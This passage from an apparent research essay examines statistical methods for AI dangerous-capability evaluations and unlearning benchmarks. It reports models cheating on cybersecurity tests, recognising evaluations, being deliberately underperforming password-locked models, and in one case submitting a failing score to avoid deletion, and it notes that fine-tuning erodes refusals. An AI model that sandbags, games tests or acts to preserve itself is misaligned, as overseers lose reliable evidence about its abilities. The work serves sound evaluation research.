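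Their comparison is a little unfair to conventional statistics. They use a paired t-test, which requires equal numbers of results, and complain that researchers would have to discard or invent data. But the coding questions aren't paired with the reasoning questions, and an ordinary two-sample test works with unequal numbers.

The priors in this example would also be a poor choice for a dangerous capability. Before testing, they put the probability of a success rate below 1% at well under one in a thousand, which would push estimates upwards. They also assume that domains barely differ, with σ_domain around 0.1 or less, although coding and reasoning turned out to be about 1.8 apart on the logit scale. The example had enough data to outweigh this prior, with thousands of questions, but 30 attempts would be too few. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what results the priors imply before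 fitting the model, which should reveal both problems.

The agent test is closer to a dangerous-capability evaluation. Four AI models attempted GAIA's 165 tasks, with ten repeats per task in each setting, for a total of 11,650 results. On most tasks, the models either succeeded every time or failed every time. HiBayES gives each task its own success rate:

k ~ Binomial(n, θ)

θ ~ Beta(pφ, (1 − p)φ)

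logit(p) = model + difficulty + γ × reasoning effort + task

The parameter φ controls the overdispersion, and γ is the effect of longer reasoning. This version predicted the results better than an otherwise identical binomial one. Longer reasoning helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but helped o1 only on the easy and medium tasks.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four ways of measuring uncertainty: treating all results as independent, bootstrapping individual items, bootstrapping whole clusters, and fitting a hierarchical Bayesian model. Bootstrapping repeatedly resamples the results to see how much an estimate varies. The first two methods ignored the hierarchy and gave biased estimates, which could make models look different when they weren't. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the hierarchy, but its estimates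 shifted substantially with the amount of data. The hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. That is an advantage when tasks are expensive, although a strong prior can also keep a wrong estimate stable.

The bootstrap has a more basic problem for absence claims, because resampling 300 failures always produces 300 failures and therefore an upper bound of exactly zero. The usual standard error formula also gives zero, and Milletarì and Kundu warn against reading this as proof that the true rate is zero. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples tasks as well as attempts, but this also gives an upper bound of zero when there are no successes. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) advises against bootstrap intervals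 for evaluations with fewer than 100 items, even when there are some successes.

### Does one interval inside another show equivalence?

Luettgau and colleagues also propose a rule for comparing two models. If their 95% credible intervals don't overlap, the models differ. If the intervals partly overlap, the result is inconclusive. If one interval lies wholly inside the other, the models perform equivalently.

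The last part of this rule is wrong. Suppose one model succeeds in 2 of 5 trials and another in 2,000 of 5,000. With an even prior, the first model's interval runs from roughly 12% to 78%, and the second's from 38.6% to 41.4%. The second interval lies inside the first, so under the rule, the models count as equivalent. But the first interval is wide only because there were just five trials, and the first model's true success rate could easily be 20% or 70%.

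Comparing the difference between the two success rates with a margin of 5 percentage points gives a more sensible answer. The 90% credible interval for the difference runs from −25 to +33 points, far outside the margin in both directions. The probability that the difference is within the margin is only about 21%.

The rule can also miss equivalence when there is plenty of data. Suppose two models succeed in 2,000 and 2,010 out of 5,000 trials each. Their intervals are almost equally wide and slightly offset, so neither contains the other and the result is inconclusive under the rule. Yet the 90% interval for the difference is −1.4 to +1.8 points, which easily shows equivalence within 5 points.

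A developer who used the rule for a safety claim would have a reason to test less, because they could declare a new model equivalent to a thoroughly tested safe one after five trials but probably not after 5,000.

### The average and the worst group

Partial pooling can also hide a dangerous capability. Suppose a model attempts ten groups of 30 different tasks, once each. It fails every task in nine groups but solves 3 of the 30 in the tenth. Its success rate is 1% overall but 10% in the tenth group. If every task had the same success rate, all three successes would fall in the same group only about 0.9% of the time, so the model's success rate probably is higher on the tenth group's tasks.

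A hierarchical model pulls the estimate for the worst group towards the average, and the pull is stronger when the evaluators expect groups to differ less. In a beta-binomial model with an average rate of 1%, the estimate for the worst group is 7.9% if the correlation within groups is 0.1, and 3.1% if it is 0.01. With priors like those in the first HiBayES example, the estimate would be barely higher than the average.

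Some pooling is reasonable, because the worst group's result is often partly bad luck. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) simulated clinical trials of a drug that fails in one subgroup of patients. For the subgroup that looked worst, pooled estimates were substantially more accurate than separate ones. *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024) also found that pooling reduced the overall error. But the separate estimates had the advantage that their 95% intervals contained the true effect between 94% and 97% of the time in every subgroup.

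A safety claim about misuse needs that kind of guarantee, because attackers choose their tasks. Developers should therefore base the claim on separate bounds for each group and use pooled estimates as a supplement, for example to decide where to test further. An average is better suited to accidents in ordinary use, if evaluators weight each group by how often its tasks come up.

In the example, the exact 95% upper bound is 2.6% for the average but 23.9% for the worst group. The second figure is the largest of the ten groups' separate bounds and needs no correction for multiple tests, for the same reason that a joint claim about ten capabilities needs none. Even if all 300 attempts had failed, the bound for the worst group would have been 9.5%. Showing that every group is below 1% takes at least 299 attempts per group, or 2,990 in total.

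*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) reports a real case in which an average hid low accuracy in some groups. It tests AI systems that use a threshold, set on pooled data, to decide whether to answer a question or defer. The threshold worked well for most subjects, but in law and three reasoning subtasks only 71% to 81% of the answers given were correct.

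Evaluators can also choose groups that hide a problem. If the three successes had been spread across several broad categories, no group would have stood out. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) shows how to estimate the worst performance over every subpopulation of a given size, such as any tenth of the data, without naming the groups beforehand. Untested groups are also a risk. If the ten groups were random draws from a larger population, the next group would have a one-in-11 chance of having a higher success rate than any of them.

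The success rate per attempt may also be the wrong quantity if users can retry. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training on simulated business tasks. Training raised its average success rate per attempt by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the type of business. But when they counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and with 20 attempts it almost disappeared. Training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable at tasks it could already solve. Safety training could similarly make successes rarer without reducing the number of tasks a persistent user can get done.

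Developers can make their results much easier to check by publishing the number of successes and attempts for every task. Kaur also asks them to report the correlation between attempts, and to give both the exact bound on the raw counts and a bound that allows for this correlation. None of the nine developer documents in Kaur's review gave enough information to work out the correlation.

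## Does a model that refuses or fails under test lack the capability?

A model that refuses or fails under test may still have the capability. It may fail because its developer trained it to decline, because the evaluators gave it poor prompts or tools, or because it behaves differently in tests. Every bound so far applies to one model under one test procedure, and another procedure may give a very different result. To interpret a failure, evaluators need to know how often a model with the capability would succeed under their procedure.

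### Two detection rates

Kaur describes a test procedure by two detection rates. The first, q1, is the probability that the procedure finds the capability in a model that has it. The second, q0, is the probability that it reports the capability in a model that lacks it. If the procedure finds nothing, the result favours absence by a factor of:

(1 − q0) / (1 − q1)

This is a Bayes factor, and the factors from independent repeats multiply together. Kaur reports it in bits, where each bit doubles the odds. The table shows how much evidence one failed campaign provides, and how many campaigns would have to fail to favour absence by at least 100 to 1.

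| q1 | q0 | Factor from one failure | Bits | Failures needed for 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 3.2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | No number is enough |

A procedure that finds 90% of dangerous models can therefore provide strong evidence or none at all, depending on q0.

A procedure can find a capability that isn't there, for example when a model gets a right answer without the skill that the task is meant to measure. The UK AI Security Institute checked whether five leading models tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests, such as by searching online for the solution. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five made such attempts, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. If the attempts succeed and the scoring misses them, q0 rises. Evaluators who don't know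 q0 can use an upper bound on it, which gives a cautious figure for the strength of the evidence.

### Measuring the rates with controls

Positive controls provide an estimate of q1, and models known to lack the capability provide an estimate of q0 in the same way.

A few controls are not enough to establish a high detection rate. If the procedure succeeds in all five campaigns on positive controls, the 95% lower bound on q1 is 55% (0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55). With q0 at 0.1, one failed campaign on the model under test could then favour absence by as little as a factor of 2. If q0 also comes from five campaigns, none of which gave a false alarm, its upper bound is 45% and the factor falls to 1.2. Evaluators need 29 successes in 29 campaigns to show that q1 is at least 90%.

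Each campaign is a single trial, however many prompts it contains. Kaur counts a second campaign as a separate trial only if the evaluators start again with a different tester or random seed and carry nothing over.

Even separate campaigns can fail for the same reason. Suppose a procedure has a q1 of 0.9 because it always works on nine capable models in ten and never works on the tenth. If there are no false alarms, one failed campaign favours absence by a factor of 10. Three failed campaigns still favour it by only 10, although treating them as independent would give 1,000. Kaur similarly argues that if a model adopts one strategy for everything it takes to be a test, that strategy limits how much all the tests together can reveal.

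### A formal model of missed dangers

An early mathematical treatment of this problem came from Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place AI systems on a single scale of danger, y, and give each part of the scale a "test sensitivity", r, the rate at which tests detect danger at that level. The evaluators' estimate of a system's danger is the highest level that any test detects. If the true level is y, the threshold that matters is y*, and the sensitivity is constant between them, the probability that every test misses the crossing is:

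exp(−r × (y − y*))

Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a scale from 0 to 10 and a threshold of 5. Their results correspond to sensitivities of 0.5 and 2. At a sensitivity of 0.5, a system one level past the threshold goes undetected 61% of the time, and a system at level 10 goes undetected 8% of the time. At a sensitivity of 2, a system one level past the threshold goes undetected 14% of the time.

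They then suppose that evaluators have few tests for dangers above level 6, so sensitivity there falls to 0.1. The chance of missing a system at level 10 rises to about 40% if the sensitivity below level 6 is 0.5, but only to about 9% if it is 2. If the threshold lies in the poorly tested range, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80% in both cases. Evaluators therefore need good tests above the threshold as well as up to it, since a harder test may catch a system that an easier one missed.

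Under the formula, each test gives an independent chance of detection. That is too optimistic for a model that refuses every dangerous request or holds back in every test, because a single cause defeats all of them. Bova and colleagues also assume there are no false alarms. They estimate only a lower bound on danger and leave what a system can't do to later work. They found it difficult to infer test sensitivities from published evaluations by two testing organisations, Apollo Research and METR. Positive controls at several levels of ability would be the natural way to estimate those sensitivities.

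### Refusal is not inability

Safety fine-tuning mainly changes what a model tends to write. A low rate of harmful answers in a test therefore puts a bound on how often the model gives such answers to similar prompts, but not on its ability.

Suppose a model has 300 chances to do a dangerous task and never succeeds. The upper bound on its success rate is 1.0%. But if it refused 290 times, it made only 10 real attempts. The upper bound on its success rate when it tries is then 26%, assuming the tasks it accepted were typical of the ones it refused. If it refused all 300 times, evaluators can't infer anything about its ability from the results. Evaluators should therefore count refusals separately from failed attempts.

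In Claude 2's model card, Anthropic reported harmful output on 4 of 328 prompts but did not say how many of the five responses sampled for each prompt were harmful. Kaur notes that, according to the card, about half of the responses to one of those prompts were harmful. If a single harmful response was enough to count a prompt, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. Because the responses were compared with a standard refusal, either rate would measure how often the model complied, not the extent of its knowledge.

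One way to separate ability from willingness is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has had little or no training to refuse. Anthropic did this to test whether Claude Opus 5 could run a covert influence campaign on its own. The helpful-only version fell well short of the ability needed, while the fully trained version refused. Only the helpful-only result is evidence that the model lacked the ability. Anthropic later found that a helpful-only variant of Claude Opus 5.5 was better at such campaigns than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1, a ranking that refusal rates could not have shown.

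Evaluators can also train the model on the dangerous task and then measure its performance. This covers more of what an attacker who can fine-tune the model could do, and it can reveal abilities that prompting doesn't.

A third approach is to have experts try to get past the refusals and record how long it takes. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement, says that the institute's testers needed minutes to find a general way around the safety rules of one generation of model and several hours for the next, a roughly 40-fold improvement. A team that stopped after an hour would have reported that the newer model's safeguards held. A failed attempt is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how much time and skill went into it. Even a long failed attempt doesn't show what the model could do without its safeguards.

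### Do refusals survive further training?

A model's refusals often don't survive further training, even when that training has nothing to do with safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes a consistent pattern in which fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless data sharply raises the share of harmful requests it complies with. In some earlier experiments, the damage was nearly complete after as few as 100 training examples and then levelled off.

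In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on school-level mathematics problems substantially weakened the safety of two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than training on harmful material did. A method designed to protect the model's internal basis for refusing preserved safety much better, with competitive scores in mathematics. Such methods can help a company adapt a model without accidentally weakening its safety, but they don't constrain an attacker, who can leave them out.

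These results matter for claims that a model lacks a capability, because training on mathematics problems doesn't teach a model to write attack software. If it gives a correct and detailed answer to a dangerous question after such training, it almost certainly had the knowledge beforehand. But most of these experiments measure only whether the model complies, and a compliant answer can still be useless, so evaluators have to check the content of the answers before drawing conclusions about ability.

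An earlier study, *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024), measured toxic language instead of refusals. The researchers fine-tuned six small models on about 15,000 ordinary instructions and tested each on 2,400 prompts. Toxic output increased in five of the models, and in Gemma-2B it rose from 1.1% to 8.8%. They also tested popular versions that other people had fine-tuned and shared online, and found the changes in toxicity hard to predict. A version of Llama-2 tuned to be "uncensored" gave toxic output on 10% of prompts, but a similar version of Gemma-2 did so on only 0.8%.

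Llama-2-7B was the exception among the six. Its credible interval for the change included zero, so Hawkins and colleagues could not conclude that toxicity had changed. Toxic outputs went from about 150 to about 140 out of 2,400, and the 90% confidence interval for the change runs from roughly −1.6 to +0.7 percentage points. A non-inferiority test with a margin of 1 percentage point fixed in advance would have supported a more useful conclusion, that this training did not make the model meaningfully more toxic on those prompts.

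### Auditing a model for change

A developer who has tested one version of a model may want to know whether the results still hold after fine-tuning. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed a sequential test for this. It needs only the ability to send prompts to both versions, and works as follows:

1. The auditor sends the same prompts to the old and new versions.
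2. A scoring function rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity.
3. A small neural network, φ, trained on earlier batches, bets on how the two sets of scores will differ.
4. The auditor starts with a stake of 1. For each pair of scores, b from the old version and b′ from the new one, the stake is multiplied by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε, where ε is the amount of change that the auditor will tolerate.
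5. If the stake reaches 20, the auditor concludes that the behaviour has changed by more than ε.

If the true change is within the tolerance, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Wald's sequential test for a success rate relies on the same limit.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each along the way. For Llama 3, the test detected a difference between the original and even the closest versions almost 80% of the time, using up to 2,000 prompts. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. The test also detected changes from ordinary fine-tuning. One model trained on a mixture of harmless tasks, including explaining code and detecting stereotypes, became more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

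This test is useful for detecting changes, but it can't show that nothing has changed. Its null hypothesis is that the change is within the tolerance, so an audit that detects no larger change may simply have used too few prompts. To support a claim of "no meaningful change", the auditor would have to reverse the hypotheses, for instance with an equivalence test on the average scores. Richter and colleagues also warn that their test isn't designed to detect very isolated changes, such as a backdoor that responds only to a particular trigger. An equivalence test on averages could also miss such changes.

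### From test prompts to real use

Even a perfect measurement of a model's behaviour in a test applies only to that test's mix of prompts. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 requests that real users sent to chatbots. Similarity in wording averaged 0.18 between prompts within the benchmarks, but 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real requests. A measure based on meaning gave almost the same figures.

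That gap is less damaging than it looks, because the real requests came mostly from ordinary users, and a test for misuse should differ from ordinary use. The test should be compared with what attackers type, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such prompts.

A clean test result limits the harm rate in real use only under some assumption about how test prompts relate to real ones. Suppose no kind of prompt is more than ten times as common in real use as in the test. The harm rate in real use is then at most ten times the test rate, so 520 clean prompts, which bound the test rate at 0.57%, bound the real rate at 5.7%. This assumption is more reasonable for accidents than for deliberate misuse, because attackers can violate it by concentrating on whatever works.

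### Models that recognise tests

A model might also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can do this. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model to say which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would pick out the evaluation between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model scored highest.

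Measuring this ability raises the same elicitation problem as measuring a dangerous one. Questions that worked well on one model could produce scores little better than chance on another, and using one fixed set for every model lowered some scores by up to 8 points. Li and colleagues therefore chose the best questions for each model separately. They measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether models do so unprompted or act on it.

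Developers' reports suggest that models increasingly recognise tests without being prompted. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Models' statements are also a poor guide to whether they have recognised a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, but mentioned it in only 2.3% of interactions.

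There is less evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models which reason step by step behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

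For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's investigators linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how large these effects are, or whether they make the model look safer or more dangerous. The criticism is fair, since small, harmless adjustments in 43% of transcripts would matter much less than hiding a dangerous skill in 1%.

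Evaluators could use a non-inferiority test to check whether a model does worse when it thinks it is being tested. They would compare its success rate on tasks it takes to be tests with its rate on matched tasks it takes to be real, and try to rule out that the second rate is higher by more than a chosen margin. If both rates are near 50% and the margin is 5 percentage points, this takes about 1,240 attempts in each condition for 80% power. The hard part is making dangerous tasks that a model takes to be real, and this gets harder as models get better at recognising tests.

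### Deliberate underperformance

The most serious form of this problem is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found models can sometimes sandbag when told to, but had no evidence that they do so spontaneously. IAPS describes a more worrying test, in which a model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. This shows that models can sandbag without a direct instruction, but not how often they would do so in an ordinary evaluation.

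Researchers can study how to detect deliberate underperformance by building models that do it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a contest between two teams. The red team made five models. Two had hidden abilities that appeared only when the prompt contained a password. With the password, each had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one task. The other three were benign but could have odd habits that might arouse suspicion. The blue team had to find the underperformers without knowing the password.

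The blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It caught one of the two underperformers but also flagged all three benign models, so in the notation above, q1 was 1/2 and q0 was 3/3. The only model it cleared was an underperformer. Five models are far too few to estimate these rates well, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, but the result does not support clearing a model by these methods.

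In a second phase, the blue team could train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question brought out the full ability of both underperformers. It sometimes improved the benign models too, which made it hard to tell which models had been underperforming. The team still classified only two of the five correctly.

To support a claim of absence, evaluators can train the model, test it again and apply the upper bound to the new score, without establishing why it scored badly before training. If a benign model also improves, the original test probably underestimated it, and the higher score is the one that matters for safety. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for removing possible sandbagging, but consider it less reliable for detecting it.

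### How far strong elicitation can go

A failed test can be good evidence that a model lacks a capability if evaluators use strong elicitation and positive controls, which are models known to have the capability. Suppose evaluators take a helpful-only version of the model, train it on demonstrations of the dangerous task, and give it good tools and expert help. If it still fails, and the same procedure brings out the capability in nearly every positive control, including some built to refuse or underperform, then a missing capability explains the failure much better than a weak test does. The controls should include such models because a procedure that works on a cooperative model may not work on one that hides its ability.

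The evidence for such procedures is still limited. Two successes on two underperforming models put the 95% lower bound on the detection rate at 22%. Both models came from the same base model, Llama-3.3-70B, and the tasks had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a password-controlled ability may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for reasons of their own. The training also had to use the task being tested, because neither demonstrations of other tasks nor training the models not to refuse reliably restored performance. For a dangerous task that nobody has completed, evaluators may have no correct demonstration to use.

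The detection rate measured on the controls must also hold for the model under test. Kaur points out that if the tested model recognises evaluations and the control does not, that rate will be too high. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as limitations that those capabilities might be stronger, and awareness of evaluations more widespread, than Anthropic believes. Repeating the same tests would not reduce either uncertainty. Evaluators would need controls that more closely resemble the tested model, or procedures that work whether or not the model knows it is being tested.

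## Can an unlearned model be shown to match one that never learned?

Evaluators can show that an unlearned model matches one never trained on the removed material, within a stated margin on a particular measure, if they have a model of the second kind to compare it with. They usually lack one, and most published comparisons use a test that cannot show a match.

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities. The training data it should forget is the forget set, and the rest is the retain set. Ideally, nobody could tell the unlearned model apart from a never-trained reference, a model trained in the same way on the retain set alone.

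### What a perfect match would mean

Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data produce different models. The formal definition therefore compares probabilities. Let D be the full training data, F the forget set, A the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. In one common form, U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if these two conditions hold for every set S of possible models:

P[U(A(D), F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D without F) ∈ S] + δ

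P[A(D without F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[U(A(D), F) ∈ S] + δ

In words, unlearning and retraining must be about equally likely to produce any given kind of model. ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows for small exceptions. Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is 0.01, and a test for spotting unlearned models wrongly flags 5% of retrained ones. That test can flag at most about 6.5% of unlearned models (1.105 × 5% + 1%), so it is nearly useless.

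The guarantee covers every run that might have happened, so it has to come from a proof. Showing by experiment that even one particular bad outcome has less than a 1% chance would take about 300 unlearning runs. Methods with such proofs exist, but Yu, He and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that they typically need more than the forget set. Some need the retain data, and others work only if the developer trained the original model in a particular way.

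Without a proof, evaluators need a reference model that never learned the material, which means training again without it. This is expensive even for fairly small models. In *SALMUBench*, Selvas-Sala, Kang and Gomez (2026) report that training such a reference for CLIP, a type of model that matches images with text, took about 65 hours on 128 Nvidia H100 chips. A large language model would cost far more, and each new forget set would need its own reference. For dangerous knowledge, the developer would also have to find every passage in the training data that teaches it.

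A reference model that was never trained on the forget set may still have the capability if it learned the same skill from other material. Matching the unlearned model to this reference would show that the forget set no longer influences it, but not that it is safe.

### A benchmark that rewards small samples

The TOFU benchmark, which Maini and colleagues released in 2024, tests unlearning with invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on questions and answers about these authors, then try to make it forget some of them. The reference is a second copy fine-tuned without the ones to be forgotten, which takes much less compute than retraining from scratch. Because the authors are invented, neither model could have learned about them from other training text.

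TOFU's measure of success is called forget quality. For each question about the forgotten authors, researchers calculate a "truth ratio", which compares the probabilities that the model gives to wrong and right answers. They then compare the unlearned model's ratios with the reference's using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test:

1. For every possible value of the ratio, find the share of each model's results at or below it.
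2. Find the value where the two shares differ most. This difference is the gap, which runs from 0 (identical results) to 1 (no overlap).
3. Calculate the p-value for this gap, with the null hypothesis that both sets of results come from the same distribution.

Forget quality is this p-value, and TOFU counts anything above 0.05 as indistinguishable from the reference. This makes it easier to succeed with fewer questions:

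| Questions | Largest gap that passes | p-value for a gap of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 200 | 0.135 | 0.02 |
| 400 | 0.095 | 0.0002 |

The first and third rows match the sizes of two of TOFU's forget sets, which cover 1% and 5% of its authors. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) tested a method, GUARD-IT, on both sets. With 40 questions, it passed on a 1-billion-parameter model (p = 0.77) and a 3-billion-parameter one (p = 0.92). With 200 questions, it failed on both models (p = 0.0014 and 0.0043).

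Turani and colleagues explain that forget quality "measures detectability rather than magnitude" and that the larger forget set gives the test more power. Their p-values imply that the gap rose from 0.15 to 0.19 on the smaller model and from 0.125 to 0.175 on the larger one. The match therefore got somewhat worse, but most of the fall in the p-values came from the extra questions. With only 40 questions, the larger model's gap of 0.175 would have given a p-value of 0.58.

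An equivalence test has to rule out a gap of a given size at every value of the truth ratio. If the widest gap is near the middle of the distributions, where sampling error is greatest, the upper limit on the true gap for the smaller model is about 0.33 with 40 questions and 0.27 with 200. The 200-question result, which fails under TOFU's rule, is therefore slightly better evidence of a close match than the 40-question result, which passes. Neither is good evidence, because a gap of 0.27 is still large.

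The 40 questions are also not independent, because they concern only two authors.

Forget quality can still rank methods tested on the same questions, because a smaller gap always gives a higher p-value. But a broken model can score well. PDU, one of the methods Turani and colleagues compared, passed on the larger model with a p-value of 0.58, but a gibberish classifier rated the unlearned model's answers as largely incoherent.

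### A benchmark that nothing can pass

SALMUBench has the opposite problem. Selvas-Sala and colleagues created 774 fictional people, with pictures of each and private details such as phone numbers and jobs. They trained a "Clean" CLIP model on about 400 million ordinary image-text pairs, and a "Compromised" one on the same data plus 60,000 pairs linking the people to their details. The Clean model serves as the reference because it was never trained on the private details, and unlearning methods try to remove those details from the Compromised model.

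Selvas-Sala and colleagues test whether the unlearned model differs from its target on each measure. They write that "the ideal outcome for all statistical tests is a non-significant result". The forget set contains 30,468 pairs, so these tests can detect tiny differences. None of the nine unlearning methods in their main comparison produced a non-significant result on any of the five measures of forgetting.

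One of these measures shows how misleading that can be. The model ranks 2,001 captions for each picture, and its score is the average of 1 divided by the correct caption's rank. The Compromised model scores 0.236 and the Clean model 0.001. Four of the unlearning methods also score 0.001, but none counts as a statistical match for the Clean model.

An equivalence test with a margin of 0.01, about 4% of the difference between the Compromised and Clean models, gives a more useful answer:

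- **Difference:** Scores that both round to 0.001 can differ by at most 0.001.
- **Standard error:** Each picture's score is between 0 and 1, and the average is at most 0.0015. The standard deviation therefore can't exceed √0.0015, or about 0.039. With 30,468 pictures per model, the standard error of the difference is at most about 0.0003.
- **Result:** The 90% confidence interval lies within about 0.0015 of zero, well inside the margin.

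All four methods pass. They would still pass if every picture of the same person gave the same result, which would widen the limit to about 0.005.

But a method that matches the Clean model on one measure may not match it on others. Another measure is the average similarity that a model assigns to a picture and its private caption. The Clean model scores 0.142, and the four methods that passed the retrieval test score 0.210, 0.023, 0.022 and −0.429. All nine methods differ from the Clean model's score by more than 0.06. The three lowest of those four scores suggest that the models push the forgotten people away from their details, which a model that had never seen them would not do.

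### Equivalence tests in unlearning research

Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) used TOST in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*. They say the method "appears not to have been used" for equivalence claims in the unlearning literature, where researchers usually judge similarity by eye.

One study examined SalUn, which makes an image classifier forget one class of pictures by changing only the weights that seem most relevant to that class. To test whether the choice of weights matters, the study compared SalUn with versions that changed randomly chosen weights or all of them. It used a margin of 5 percentage points, set in advance based on the variation between training runs.

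All three versions stopped naming the forgotten class, but Habbati and colleagues tried to recover it from the models' internal activity. They averaged the activity for five pictures of the forgotten class and checked how often the activity for new pictures of that class was closer to this average than to the averages for other classes. On CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten classes, recovery rates were 93.2% for SalUn, 93.9% for random weights and 93.6% for all weights. The rates for each pair of versions were equivalent within 5 percentage points (p < 0.001).

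The three versions were therefore equivalent to each other, so choosing the weights carefully made no meaningful difference. None of them matched a model that had never learned the class, because the class was far easier to recover from all three than from a classifier retrained without it, which had a recovery rate of 41.5%.

The results on CIFAR-100, which has 100 narrower classes, were less clear. Habbati and colleagues tested ten of the classes. The three versions differed by under 2 points, but recovery varied too much from class to class to establish equivalence. They calculate that this comparison would need roughly 40 classes, which is too low for the same reason as Singh's sample sizes for compressed models. With their standard deviation of 13 points between classes, 80% power requires about 58 classes. CIFAR-100 has enough classes for that, so the larger test would have taken more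 work but no new data.

The only comparison between the unlearned models and the retrained one was an ordinary significance test. On CIFAR-100, SalUn and retraining both had recovery rates of 25.5%, and the difference of 0.0 points was "not significant". By the standards of TOFU or SALMUBench, this would be a perfect result. But an equivalence test with ten classes and the same 13-point standard deviation gives a 90% interval of −7.5 to +7.5 points and a p-value of about 0.13. The comparison therefore doesn't show equivalence within 5 points, even though the observed difference is zero.

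Collecting more data wouldn't make this comparison very informative either. An untrained network had a recovery rate of 22.4%, nearly as high as the other two networks, so the measure barely distinguishes a model that has learned a class from one that hasn't. Habbati and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that SalUn works as well as retraining on CIFAR-100. Before relying on any equivalence result, evaluators should check that the original model scores well outside the margin.

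A month earlier, *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) had also used TOST on unlearned models. Scharrenberg and Sun fine-tuned a small Llama model on passages from old Dutch literature, in modern Dutch and English translations, then made it unlearn some of the works. An AI judge scored how closely the model's writing resembled the originals in style, character and plot, and standard formulas measured literal copying. All scores ran from 0 to 1, and the equivalence margin was 0.1.

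None of the 18 comparisons in Scharrenberg and Sun's main table showed equivalence within the margin. They call equivalence "rejected" whenever the p-value is above 0.05, but a failed equivalence test leaves the question open. For similarity in world-building in English, the observed difference of 0.08 was inside the margin and the p-value was 0.30, so the true difference could easily be small enough to ignore.

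To show that a difference is larger than the margin, a researcher has to run the test in the other direction. The reversed test's p-value is one minus the reported p-value, so a reported value of 0.95 or more is evidence that the difference exceeds the margin. Only three of the 18 comparisons reach that level, all of them measuring literal copying, and the other 15 are inconclusive.

It is also unclear which models these tests compared. The text describes comparing the unlearned model with the original model before fine-tuning, but the table gives scores for the fine-tuned and unlearned models, and only on works the model was supposed to keep. The tests therefore seem to measure damage to retained knowledge, not whether the model returned to its earlier state.

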